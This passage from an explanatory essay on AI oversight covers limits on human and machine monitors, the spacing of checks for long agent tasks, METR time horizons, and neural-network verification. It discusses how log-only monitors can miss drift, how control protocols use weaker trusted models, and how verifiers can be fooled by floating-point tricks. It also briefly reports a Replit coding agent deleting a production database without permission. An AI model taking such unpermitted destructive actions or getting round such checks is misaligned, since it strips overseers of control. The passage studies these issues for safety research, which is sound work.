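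The physicist Roger Penrose made a more cautious claim in 1994, that human mathematicians are "not using a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true. They could still be using an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that nobody can know is sound. Penrose also offered a stronger argument, which the logicians Stewart Shapiro and Per Lindström criticised and which he was still defending in 2006. Gödel leaned towards thinking that minds surpass machines, but he claimed to have proved only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems of arithmetic are beyond any proof a human could conceive. He allowed that brain science might one day show, with empirical certainty, that the brain is a machine. In Feferman's view, none of the arguments from Gödel's theorem rules this out.

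The debate is also about an idealised mathematician who has unlimited time and can understand sentences of any length, while the clerk in the shop has only an afternoon. Even if Lucas were right, the clerk would gain only one arithmetical sentence that a given machine couldn't prove, and only after establishing that the machine's reasoning was consistent.

### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, draw a narrower conclusion from the same mathematics. They do not claim that people surpass every AI system, only that a system cannot have all three of the following properties:

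- **Accurate:** the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that the system is accurate, whether because of a proof, tests or anything else.
- **Human-level:** the system can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Under the third definition, a system doesn't qualify if a person can solve even one problem that it can't, no matter how many others it solves.

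The main proof concerns deciding whether a program is well-behaved, which here means that it halts on every input. Let A be an AI system that answers "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest version, A always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a "Gödel program" that runs A on its own code. The program loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and halts if A answers anything else.

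Like Pérez-Acle's self-referring program, this one misbehaves if approved, so an accurate A can't approve it. It halts if A gives any other answer, so "not well-behaved" would also be wrong, and A has to answer "don't know". A person who trusts A can follow this reasoning and correctly conclude that the program halts.

In this simple version nobody needs to trust A, because anyone can run the program and watch it stop. The full proof uses a program that takes as input another program and a written record of A's reasoning. It checks whether the record is genuine and ends in approval, and if so, it produces an output that contradicts the approved program's output. Nobody can test it on every input, because there are infinitely many, so the person must assume that A is accurate. This version also covers systems that answer partly at random.

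The same idea applies to planning. A planning problem has a starting state, a goal state and a set of permitted moves, and the task is to find a route to the goal or prove that none exists. Any program can be written as a planning problem in which each stage of its run is a state, each step is a move and halting is the goal. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for every accurate, trusted system that doesn't answer at random, there is some planning problem where the system has to answer "don't know" even though a short proof shows that the goal can't be reached.

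For finite graphs, the limit is on how quickly A can tell whether a path leads from one point to another when a short program describes the graph. For any size T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a graph of about T points in which no such path exists. The underlying program halts at once if A predicts that it won't halt within T steps. As with Pérez-Acle's contrary program for time limits, A must therefore say "don't know" unless it runs for nearly T steps. But a person who trusts A can show that there is no path with a proof whose length doesn't depend on T.

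The problem remains under a looser definition of accuracy, where A may state a probability of halting as long as it is within 0.25 of the true probability. If A always finishes, there is still a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains.

The person in these proofs isn't cleverer than A, and A could write out the same reasoning with its own accuracy as a stated assumption. But A cannot give the verdict, because the program's behavior depends on A's verdict and no one else's. The person also starts from a premise that may be very hard to establish for a powerful AI system, much as Turing's reader had to accept a notation without knowing whether it was valid.

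Acting on that premise can be unwise. A refund agent might query the marketplace's checker every morning about whether the agent will ever overpay, and overpay as soon as the checker returns "never". A clerk who trusts the checker can prove that this agent is harmless and let it in. But the agent would overpay if a faulty update made the checker return "never", and turning the agent away costs the marketplace almost nothing.

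A second AI system, B, could take the person's place. If B assumes that A is accurate, it can certify A's Gödel program, because the program doesn't consult B. A copy of A couldn't do this, since it would give the same verdict as A. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that a successor system trained to solve A's problem case will have a Gödel program of its own, but people are in much the same position. A program could e-mail its code to an auditor called Alice, wait an hour, loop forever if she replies that it will halt, and halt otherwise. If Alice never makes a mistake, she can't reply that the program will halt, although any colleague can see that it will. Certifying such a program takes a checker whose verdict doesn't affect what the program does, and that checker could be another AI system.

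### A person as an oracle

Writers on oversight have adopted another idea from Turing's thesis. He imagined a machine that could consult an oracle, an unspecified source of answers to questions the machine could not settle. He said nothing about the oracle's nature except that "it cannot be a machine".

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models a person who works with an AI system as such an oracle. The machine computes until it reaches a special state, writes a question, and continues with the person's answer. The person can also answer with a stop signal. A query counts as "real" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, apart from stopping. The paper distinguishes three set-ups by how many real queries the machine makes, and discusses how each tends to fail.

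| Set-up | What the person can do | In the refund shop | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Stop the machine, but not otherwise affect the result | A clerk can halt a payment but not change it | Fatigue, too much faith in the machine, lack of courage to stop it |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real query, and the answer is the output | The agent offers several settlements and the clerk picks one | Unclear information, too little time, a biased judgement with no later check |
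| Involved interaction | Answer real queries repeatedly, with no limit set beforehand | The agent asks about the damage, drafts an offer and asks again | Unclear roles, biases that add up, many exchanges that change little |

A machine that can query a human oracle repeatedly can solve more kinds of problem than one that can query the same person only once, at the end. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for this reason, and because it gives people more chances to bring in their values and catch mistakes. But it also makes the process harder to predict and legal responsibility less clear when something goes wrong.

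They also recognise that "humans do not behave like abstract oracles". Asking twenty yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to offering one choice among 2^20 options, about a million, but no clerk could cope with that many options at once.

Their list of failures has five groups: faults in the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. One case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but misclassified them for the next 4.1 seconds. It did not warn the driver, who had been looking down, until 0.2 seconds before the impact, roughly human reaction time. The driver was held liable and the company was not. Another case is the Notre-Dame fire of April 2019, where the alarm message gave no exact location. An employee on his third day sent a guard,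 who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than half an hour passed before anybody called the fire brigade.

The oracle model leaves out these failures because it takes the answers as given. The function f can be anything, so an expert, a bored clerk and a second AI model all fit the definition. In practice, the machine may even have been able to answer a query itself. Li and colleagues similarly object that the model starts with a human oracle but does not specify when a system needs one or what justifies relying on it.

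Adding a human overseer would not make every question decidable, even if the person could answer questions that no program can. If a program could reproduce the person's answers, the agent and the person together would be equivalent to one larger program, and the halting theorem would apply to it. If no program could, the pair would be what Turing called an oracle machine, a machine that can consult an outside source of answers. Turing proved that no oracle machine can determine, for every machine with the same oracle, whether it will go on printing digits forever. A person's answers also wouldn't be useful for oversight just because no program could reproduce them, since the same is almost certainly true of an endless series of coin tosses.

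### The premise the argument still needs

The argument from undecidability to human oversight works only if people can reliably answer safety questions that neither the machine under review nor any other machine can answer. We would also need good grounds for believing that people can do this in the cases that matter, which depends partly on how often human checkers err.

Lucas defended the closest claim to this premise, and Penrose defended a more guarded version. Their claim is contested. It is also too narrow, because it concerns the truth of certain mathematical statements, while the shop wants to know whether a refund agent will behave correctly. Panigrahy and Sharan expressly avoid arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior, and Chiodo and colleagues devote much of their paper to how human answers go wrong.

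Li and colleagues don't defend the premise either, and most of their argument doesn't need it. They reserve goal-setting for people on grounds of authority, not superior insight. They also argue that a monitor's records sometimes lack a fact needed for checking, but a person who reads only those records would lack it too.

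## When do a system's own records fail to show whether it is doing what was asked?

Suppose someone logs in to the shop with Ms Keller's password, gives the number of an order she placed and asks for her 300-euro refund to go to a new bank account. The refund agent finds the order, accepts the claim and sends the money. This is what the shop's owner wanted if the person is Ms Keller, but the shop has paid a stranger if it is a thief who bought her password. In both cases the agent receives the same messages and takes the same steps, so its records are identical and the 500-euro cap holds.

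Li and colleagues base much of their case for oversight on situations like this. The shop lacks reference information, meaning trusted facts or standards from outside a system's own records. They use the term "anchor" for any point where such information or a person's judgement enters the system.

### One record, two verdicts

In this model, a run of the system has a record r and surroundings w. The record contains everything the system can read, including its inputs, intermediate states, outputs and logs. The surroundings include facts that leave no trace in r, such as who is typing. A run is permitted if the stated assumptions about the deployment allow it. A run has drifted if the goal the system is pursuing in those surroundings differs from the goal its owner set. For example, "Pay the person on this account" may mean paying the buyer in one run and a thief in another.

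If two permitted runs have the same record but only one has drifted, no monitor that reads only the record can judge both correctly (Proposition 1). To prove this, let (r, w₁) be the good run and (r, w₂) the drifted one. The monitor's verdict M(r) depends only on r, so it is the same for both runs. The correct verdicts differ, so the monitor is wrong about one run. Adding monitors that also read only r doesn't help, because their verdicts, and the result of any vote among them, still depend only on r.

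Limiting the number of steps avoids the halting problem but does not help here, since Ms Keller's refund may take only four steps. The proof does not depend on the monitor being a computer, so it also applies to clerks.

The proof is short, but it matters for a given system only if such a pair of runs exists. Li and colleagues accept that anyone applying the proposition must show that one exists for the deployment in question. An owner does not create such a pair merely by setting a goal from outside.

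Li and colleagues' main example is an invented citation. A reference with authors, title, journal and year looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a checker has to search the literature rather than read only the citing paper. An audit they cite found that about one in 277 biomedical papers published in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist. In a more technical example, an owner tells a coding agent to update a particular service, which the agent can reach only through an alias. A setting that the agent cannot see determines whether the alias leads to the right service or another one.

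Statistical detectors can still be useful. The shop could flag requests that come from a new device in the middle of the night, and measure how often the flags are right. But if a careful thief's request is identical to one Ms Keller might have sent, the detector will give both the same result.

### Where the missing fact can come from

Let z be the information that an anchor supplies. Li and colleagues show that r and z together are enough for a correct verdict exactly when no two permitted runs share both r and z but need different verdicts. This condition doesn't depend on who or what supplies z.

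For Ms Keller's refund, the shop's software could ask the bank whether the new account is in her name, or send a confirmation request to her phone. A program or an AI reviewer with access to a database can look up a citation. Li and colleagues grant that data, sensors, verifiers and procedures can carry and apply the owner's standards, and that owners can automate checking once they have validated it. A clerk who phones Ms Keller does better than a monitor that reads the transcript, but only because of the phone call, and an automated call might do just as well.

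No outside source is perfect, including a clerk's impression of the caller's voice. The thief may have opened a bank account in Ms Keller's name or stolen her phone as well. The proposition then applies again, with r and z together as the record. Each further source rules out some of the remaining pairs, but the shop can't conclude that none are left without assuming something about the world, for example that nobody can steal both a password and a phone. That assumption is part of the world model and may be wrong.

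People are harder to replace when the missing fact is what somebody wants. If the owner has never mentioned whether refunds include the delivery charge, no sensor can detect the answer. It has to come from the owner, but an AI agent can ask for it, store it and apply it from then on. The owner therefore has to supply information but doesn't have to check the system's work. Li and colleagues distinguish clarifying an existing intention like this from setting or changing the goal.

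Proposition 1 therefore supports a need for outside information, which is weaker than a need for human oversight. It does rule out automating oversight by adding more AI reviewers that all read the same log.

### How far apart can the checks be?

Li and colleagues conclude that oversight has to include checks during operation, because no algorithm can certify every possible agent in advance. This doesn't follow for a property that already has a proof, such as the refund cap. For long tasks without a proof, they offer a rule for spacing the checks.

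The rule divides the work into units, such as one cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and fixes what failed. Suppose each unit is correct with probability at least p, given that all the units before it were correct. Then L units in a row are all correct with probability at least p^L. The units need not be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier units into account.

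The designer now chooses a target t for the reliability of each segment, the stretch of work between two checks, and requires p^L ≥ t. Taking logarithms gives L ln p ≥ ln t. Since ln p is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so L ≤ ln t / ln p. The longest segment that meets the target is therefore

L* = ⌊ln t / ln p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the division gives 13.5, so L* = 13. For p = 0.999 and the same target, L* = 692. Cutting the error rate per unit from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50, makes the permitted spacing about 53 times as long.

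| Chance that a unit is correct (p) | L* for t = 0.5 | L* for t = 0.9 | L* for t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 | 10 |

A zero means even a single unit is less reliable than the target. The choice of t matters as much as p, and t = 0.5 is lenient because it allows up to half of all segments to contain a mistake when they reach their check. The formula also leaves out the resources a check takes, how good the checker is and how much harm a mistake does. Li and colleagues call the formula a design convention, separate from their theorems.

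### Eight checks or one?

The worked example is a task of 100 units with p = 0.95. The guaranteed chance of getting every unit right is only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the work needs checking. Checking after every 13 units and again at the end makes eight checks. If each check leaves correct work alone and repairs faulty work with a probability of at least 0.99, a segment has at least a 0.5133 chance of being correct before its check and at least a 0.5133 + 0.4867 × 0.99 = 0.9951 chance afterwards. The probability that all eight segments are correct after checking is therefore at least 0.9951^8, so the risk that one or more are still faulty is at most 3.83%.

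With a single check at the end, the probability that the work is faulty is at most 99.4%, and the check misses a fault at most 1% of the time, so the risk of an undetected fault is at most 0.994%. Seven extra checks seem to make the result almost four times as risky.

The 3.83% figure covers any run in which at least one check lets a mistake through, even if a later check repairs it, while the 0.994% figure covers only runs in which the finished work is wrong. Both are upper limits, and Li and colleagues warn that we can't tell from such limits alone which schedule is better.

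The comparison is fairer if each later check can also repair what earlier checks missed, again with a probability of 0.99. The finished work is then wrong only if the eighth check misses a fault. After the seventh check, the work is correct with a probability of at least 0.995, and only nine units remain, so it reaches the eighth check faulty at most 37% of the time. The finished work is therefore wrong at most 0.37% of the time, compared with 0.994% for a single check.

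The assumed repair rate of 99% is also least plausible for a single final check, which would have to find and repair every mistake in 100 units, about five on average. If it did so in only 95% of faulty runs, the upper limit on the risk would rise to nearly 5%. Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models without extended reasoning made more errors per step after earlier ones, although Qwen3, when reasoning at length, stayed relatively stable over 100 turns.

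The best reason to check along the way is that a final check can't undo some actions. A thief who has received 300 euros will not send them back. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database without permission, during a period when nobody was supposed to change the code. If every mistake in the 100-unit task were irreversible, a final check could repair none of them, and the limit on the risk would be 99.4% instead of 0.994%.

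Evenly spaced checks don't solve this either. If the agent sends the money in the fifth unit of a segment, a check after the thirteenth is too late. The check has to come just before the payment, whatever L* is. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checks before irreversible actions as well as evenly spaced ones, with automatic safeguards where events move too fast for people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly states that people cannot approve every action as agents' chains of actions grow longer. It proposes intervention points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, with fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable.

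The shop could apply this by having software check the name on every new bank account before paying, and by leaving messages and drafts for later review. Li and colleagues do not settle whether other intermediate checks are worth the effort.

### What rising reliability does to the spacing

Measurements of how reliably AI agents complete long tasks give a rough idea of p. The best-known measurements appear in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR measures task length by how long a human expert would need, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task rather than how long the agent can run. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

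In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Converting a horizon into a spacing requires an assumption about how failures build up. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest one, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, and it equals the permitted spacing for t = 0.5. If a unit is five minutes of human work, an agent with a one-hour horizon has p = 0.944 and L* = 12, and an agent with a 27-hour horizon has p = 0.998 and L* = 324.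 If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the spacing will grow about tenfold each year.

Raising the target success rate, t, greatly shortens the spacing between checks. With a constant failure rate, the spacing for t = 0.8 is about a third of the half-life, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. This roughly fits the METR figures that Li and colleagues cite for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. A constant rate would predict 18 minutes at 80%. For t = 0.99, an agent with a 27-hour half-life would need a check after every 23 minutes of human-equivalent work. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

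The assumption that the failure rate is constant may also be wrong. Ord has since concluded that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves used to estimate the time horizons cannot establish this. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others, the average success rate falls steeply at first and then flattens out, as it would if agents became more reliable during a task. Tasks do vary a lot. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a single value of p describes none of these groups well.

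Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a task stay equally easy when the task gets longer. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, doubling the number of steps lowered the average accuracy on the steps shared by the short and long versions. The largest part of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to work with. A value of p measured on short jobs can therefore be too high for long ones, which would make L* too large. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, finds no general, tested theory of how performance decays over long runs.

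Agents also do worse in everyday work than on benchmarks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its staff delegated to them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's horizons. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam extrapolated the estimates from a general index of capability instead of using METR's direct measurements. But METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work and finds that agents do worse on messy ones.

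The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. A shop that wants to use the spacing rule would have to measure p on its own refunds.

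If p keeps rising, the rule implies less and less checking. Li and colleagues point out that, for any fixed target below 1, L* grows without limit as p approaches 1. The rule also doesn't require a person to do the checking.

### Five tiers of tasks

Li and colleagues use these results to sort tasks into five tiers. They grade each task as high, medium or low on four features: how well its outputs can be checked, how long or irreversible its chain of actions is, how much people dispute its goal, and how much accountability it requires. A single system can belong to several tiers at once, as the refund agent does.

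| Tier | In the refund shop | What machines can do | What stays with people or institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines can check every output | Keeping each customer's total under the cap | All checking during operation, within the verified scope | Reviewing the specification and the verifier beforehand |
| 2. Auditors can check samples | Sorting complaints into valid and invalid | Continuous monitoring and routine decisions | Designing the audits and obtaining reliable labels |
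| 3. Long, open-ended work | Settling a dispute over several weeks | Most of the work, spaced checks and fast safeguards | Handling exceptions, with enough time and the power to stop the agent |
| 4. Setting goals | Choosing the cap | Analysis and advice | Setting and revising the goal |
| 5. Decisions someone must answer for | Approving a settlement that the law requires a manager to sign | Preparing the case and running automated checks | The final signature |

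In Tier 1, the number of anchors during operation can approach zero because people do their part at the design stage. Other tasks can also come to need fewer anchors if better instruments, a clearer goal or a more restricted environment removes the ambiguity behind Proposition 1. The shop would achieve this for Ms Keller's refund if it only sent refunds to the card used for the purchase. A thief with her password could then still request a refund, but couldn't receive it.

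An owner who accepts less than a complete guarantee can also delegate more of the checking. Li and colleagues mention experiments in which a weaker but trusted model oversaw a stronger model that might have been trying to cause harm. Combined with a small number of human audits, this improved safety.

The grades are rough, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and two engineers could put the same task in different tiers. People are involved in Tier 3 because they are currently better placed to handle the exceptions, and in Tiers 4 and 5 for reasons of authority and responsibility. Neither Proposition 1 nor the spacing rule would prevent a capable AI system with the right access from taking over the Tier 3 exceptions.

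## How much of an AI system and its surroundings can be proved safe?

The shop could prove its refund cap because the proof left out the language model and assumed four facts about payments and customers. To prove more, it would have to verify something about the model itself or justify its assumptions about the outside world. The main obstacle to verifying the model is its size. Faster computers wouldn't help justify the assumptions, because the obstacle there is a lack of evidence.

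### Verifying a neural network

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Language models also work this way, once software has converted the text into numbers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the standard problem as determining whether f(x) is in a given safe set of outputs for every x in a region X of possible inputs. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in X with an unsafe output, and the property holds if they show that none exists.

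Local robustness is the property that researchers study most. Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph as a stop sign. The verifier has to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. Such a proof covers only that photograph and its near copies, so it does not show that the network recognises stop signs in general.

Many of the networks consist of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier, showed that verifying these networks is NP-complete. This means that checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found a method that solves NP-complete problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists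 believe that none exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let a, b and c each be 1 for true or 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if c is true while a and b are both false, and 0 in every other case. It therefore detects exactly when the condition "a or b or not c" fails. A network with one such neuron for each condition can output the number of broken conditions, and a verifier that determines whether this number can ever be 0 has determined whether the puzzle has a solution. (A few extra neurons rule out values between 0 and 1.)

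### A true property that a sound method misses

Since exact answers can take too long, verifiers start with approximations. Suppose the shop uses a tiny network to score how unusual a claim is. The input x, between −1 and 1, measures how far the amount is above or below the customer's average. Two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the score is y = h₁ + h₂. At least one of the neurons is always 0, so y equals |x| and never exceeds 1. The shop wants a proof that y ≤ 1.5.

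Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range for each number in turn. Since x is between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ are each between 0 and 1. Adding their ranges puts y between 0 and 2. This is correct, because the true values all lie in that range, but it doesn't prove that y ≤ 1.5. The method doesn't account for the fact that h₁ reaches 1 only when x = 1, and h₂ only when x = −1. It is sound but not complete, and its result here is inconclusive even though the property is true.

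A better method, called CROWN, bounds each neuron by a straight line in x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

In larger networks the lines leave gaps too, so the verifier splits the problem into cases. In the small example, if x ≥ 0 then h₂ = 0, and if x ≤ 0 then h₁ = 0, so y is at most 1 either way. Enough splitting settles every question, but each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so sixty such neurons can produce 2^60 cases, about a billion billion.

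Interval bounds also get looser with each layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced CROWN's linear bounds with intervals in parts of some test networks with 256 neurons per layer. The final bounds shifted by about 2.5 in a four-layer network and by about 750 in a six-layer one.

### From 138 million parameters to a trillion

Tools for verifying neural networks compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered in July 2026, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months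 with an AI coding agent, settled 3,108.

The 94% success rate is less impressive than it sounds because competitors propose and vote for the tasks, and most of the networks are small. Network size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers a network learns in training.

| Networks in the 2026 competition | What they do | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sort sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human | 4,000 |
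| ACAS Xu | Advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers | Label small pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | Label small pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| VGG16 | Label photographs | 138 million |

Kimi K2, an open language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, or 7,000 times as many as VGG16. Even this ratio understates how far verifiers are from handling such a model. Some of the VGG16 tasks allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have only two or three layers because larger ones were too difficult to verify.

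The safeNLP networks come closest to the refund agent, since they are meant to recognise what a customer is asking. But separate software first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that labels those numbers. It shows that the network gives the right label to every point in a box containing the known rewordings of a sentence. A customer may still use a new rewording that falls outside the box.

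Checking a whole language model on free text is harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, and that a sound verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. Practical verification therefore needs inputs with a compact description. The shop could make its inputs much easier to cover by accepting claims only through a form with an order number and a choice of ten reasons, but then it may not need a language model to read the form.

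Hatfield-Dodds (2024), a software engineer who has spent years building testing tools, called model weights "completely intractable to reason about" in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that even a small model with a few billion parameters was far beyond what verification tools could usefully handle.

For ordinary language models, results since then mostly support him. *BlockCert* (2025) uses a theorem checked in Lean to give error bounds for a simplified copy of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. But the theorem requires a limit on the error in each part of the model, and those limits come partly from measurements on sample texts. The paper explicitly disclaims any guarantee for all possible inputs.

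In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified language models one layer at a time because the tools do not yet scale to a full model. To explain what a language model is doing, researchers often train a simpler stand-in network whose active parts, called features, have readable labels. A human auditor might use these labels to oversee the model, for example by blocking a request when the label "pathogen" is active. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a word in one such request with a synonym, the main labels changed from growing a pathogen to workplace culture.

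They then computed, for each layer, a proven limit on how far the stand-in could differ from the real network across a set of synonyms. Retraining the stand-in for one layer of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, lowered this limit by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that no substitution in the set would displace them. The stand-in may not be the only cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word for 21% of the mildest rewordings. An auditor who relies on the labels, whether a person or a program, is exposed to these weaknesses.

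### Networks designed to be verified

As with the refund gate, engineers can also choose a design that makes the proof easier, such as one that limits how sensitive a network is to changes in its input. Suppose a picture's top label is ahead of the runner-up by a margin m, and the network's design guarantees that changing the picture by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. If m > L × ε, which takes milliseconds to check, no change of size ε or less can alter the label. With m = 0.8, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, the margin can shrink by at most 0.6, so the label cannot change.

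*LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to image networks with billions of parameters and finds that certified robustness keeps improving as they grow. Hatfield-Dodds's remark about a few billion parameters therefore no longer holds for every network and property. But the LipNeXt design avoids attention, which language models use to relate words to each other, because attention's sensitivity is hard to limit.

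Designing a network so that its robustness can be proved can also make it less accurate. One set of networks in the 2026 competition was trained with methods intended to make robustness provable. When each colour value in a picture could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, a typical network labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and the winning verifier could certify 66.0% as both correct and robust. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks label more than 95% of the same kind of pictures correctly, but without a guarantee.

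Some of the other obstacles are engineering problems. Verifiers need a lot of graphics memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cut peak memory use by 34 to 39% for some wide networks by spreading the weights over two processors, without changing the computed bounds. Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to produce a proof that another program can check, as Lean checks mathematical proofs.

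### Real computers round their numbers

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point. Because of rounding, the order of the steps can change the result. In a common format, calculating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because the computer cannot represent 2^53 + 1 and rounds it down to 2^53. Subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order from one run or machine to the next, so the network that the shop runs differs slightly from the one in the proof.

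*No Soundness in the Real World* reports that none of the verifiers tested was sound for deployed networks. The tests used networks built to exploit differences in numerical precision and the order of operations, so the result applies more to deliberate attacks than to accidents.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched three normally trained image networks and found no certified test picture where rounding errors could help change the label at the usual values of ε. False certificates existed only for changes to a picture of about two millionths or less. Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while accuracy hardly changed. A formally verified certifier that assumed exact arithmetic still approved 9,549 of 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and at least 24 of those approvals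 were false. For a network that labels colour photographs, at least 7.9% of approvals were false.

Verifiers can account for rounding error, at least for simple networks. Murray's certifier adds a proven limit on the error to the margin required to certify a picture, and still takes only milliseconds per picture. *No Soundness in the Real World* suggests instead that the owner fix the exact order and precision of every calculation and that the verifier follow the same steps. Both methods require a more accurate description of the computer, which engineers can provide because they built it.

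### Adding a model of the world

A refund agent can do harm even if its network never behaves strangely, because the harm depends on what happens after the agent acts. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose extending the proof to an agent's effects, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. The world model has to cover what could follow from each action, with probabilities where possible, and the verifier issues a certificate that others can check.

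The verifier doesn't always have to examine the network. An AI system could submit a plan together with a proof that the plan is safe, and a small checker could reject any plan whose proof fails. The size of the network would then matter much less, and most of the difficulty would lie in the world model.

For example, suppose the payment service occasionally carries out an order twice, which could take a customer over the 500-euro cap. The specification requires the chance of this happening to anyone in a year to be below 1%. In the world model, each order has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being repeated, and the agent will make at most 5,000 payments. The chance of any repeat is then at most 5,000 × 0.000001 = 0.5%, so the agent passes. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the same calculation gives 5%, and the certificate based on the lower rate would be worthless even though its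 arithmetic was correct.

The shop cannot prove which rate is correct, so it has to estimate the rate from past payments. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, it would need about three million payments without a repeat. Even then, it would be assuming that the service will keep behaving as it has in the past, and a software update could change that behavior.

Tegmark and Omohundro's programme is more ambitious. They want proofs for the whole infrastructure that a hostile AI system might attack, including software, computer chips and the machines they control. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, AI chips that stop working outside a permitted place or after a set time, and sensors that erase their secret keys if anybody tampers with them. They deal with the halting problem by choosing designs that are easy to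 verify, the same approach used for the marketplace's gate.

### What became of ARIA's programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to put guaranteed safe AI into practice. The programme started under David Dalrymple, the first author of the proposal. It planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would combine scientific world models with proofs to check what other AI systems do. Ammann recalls in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields.

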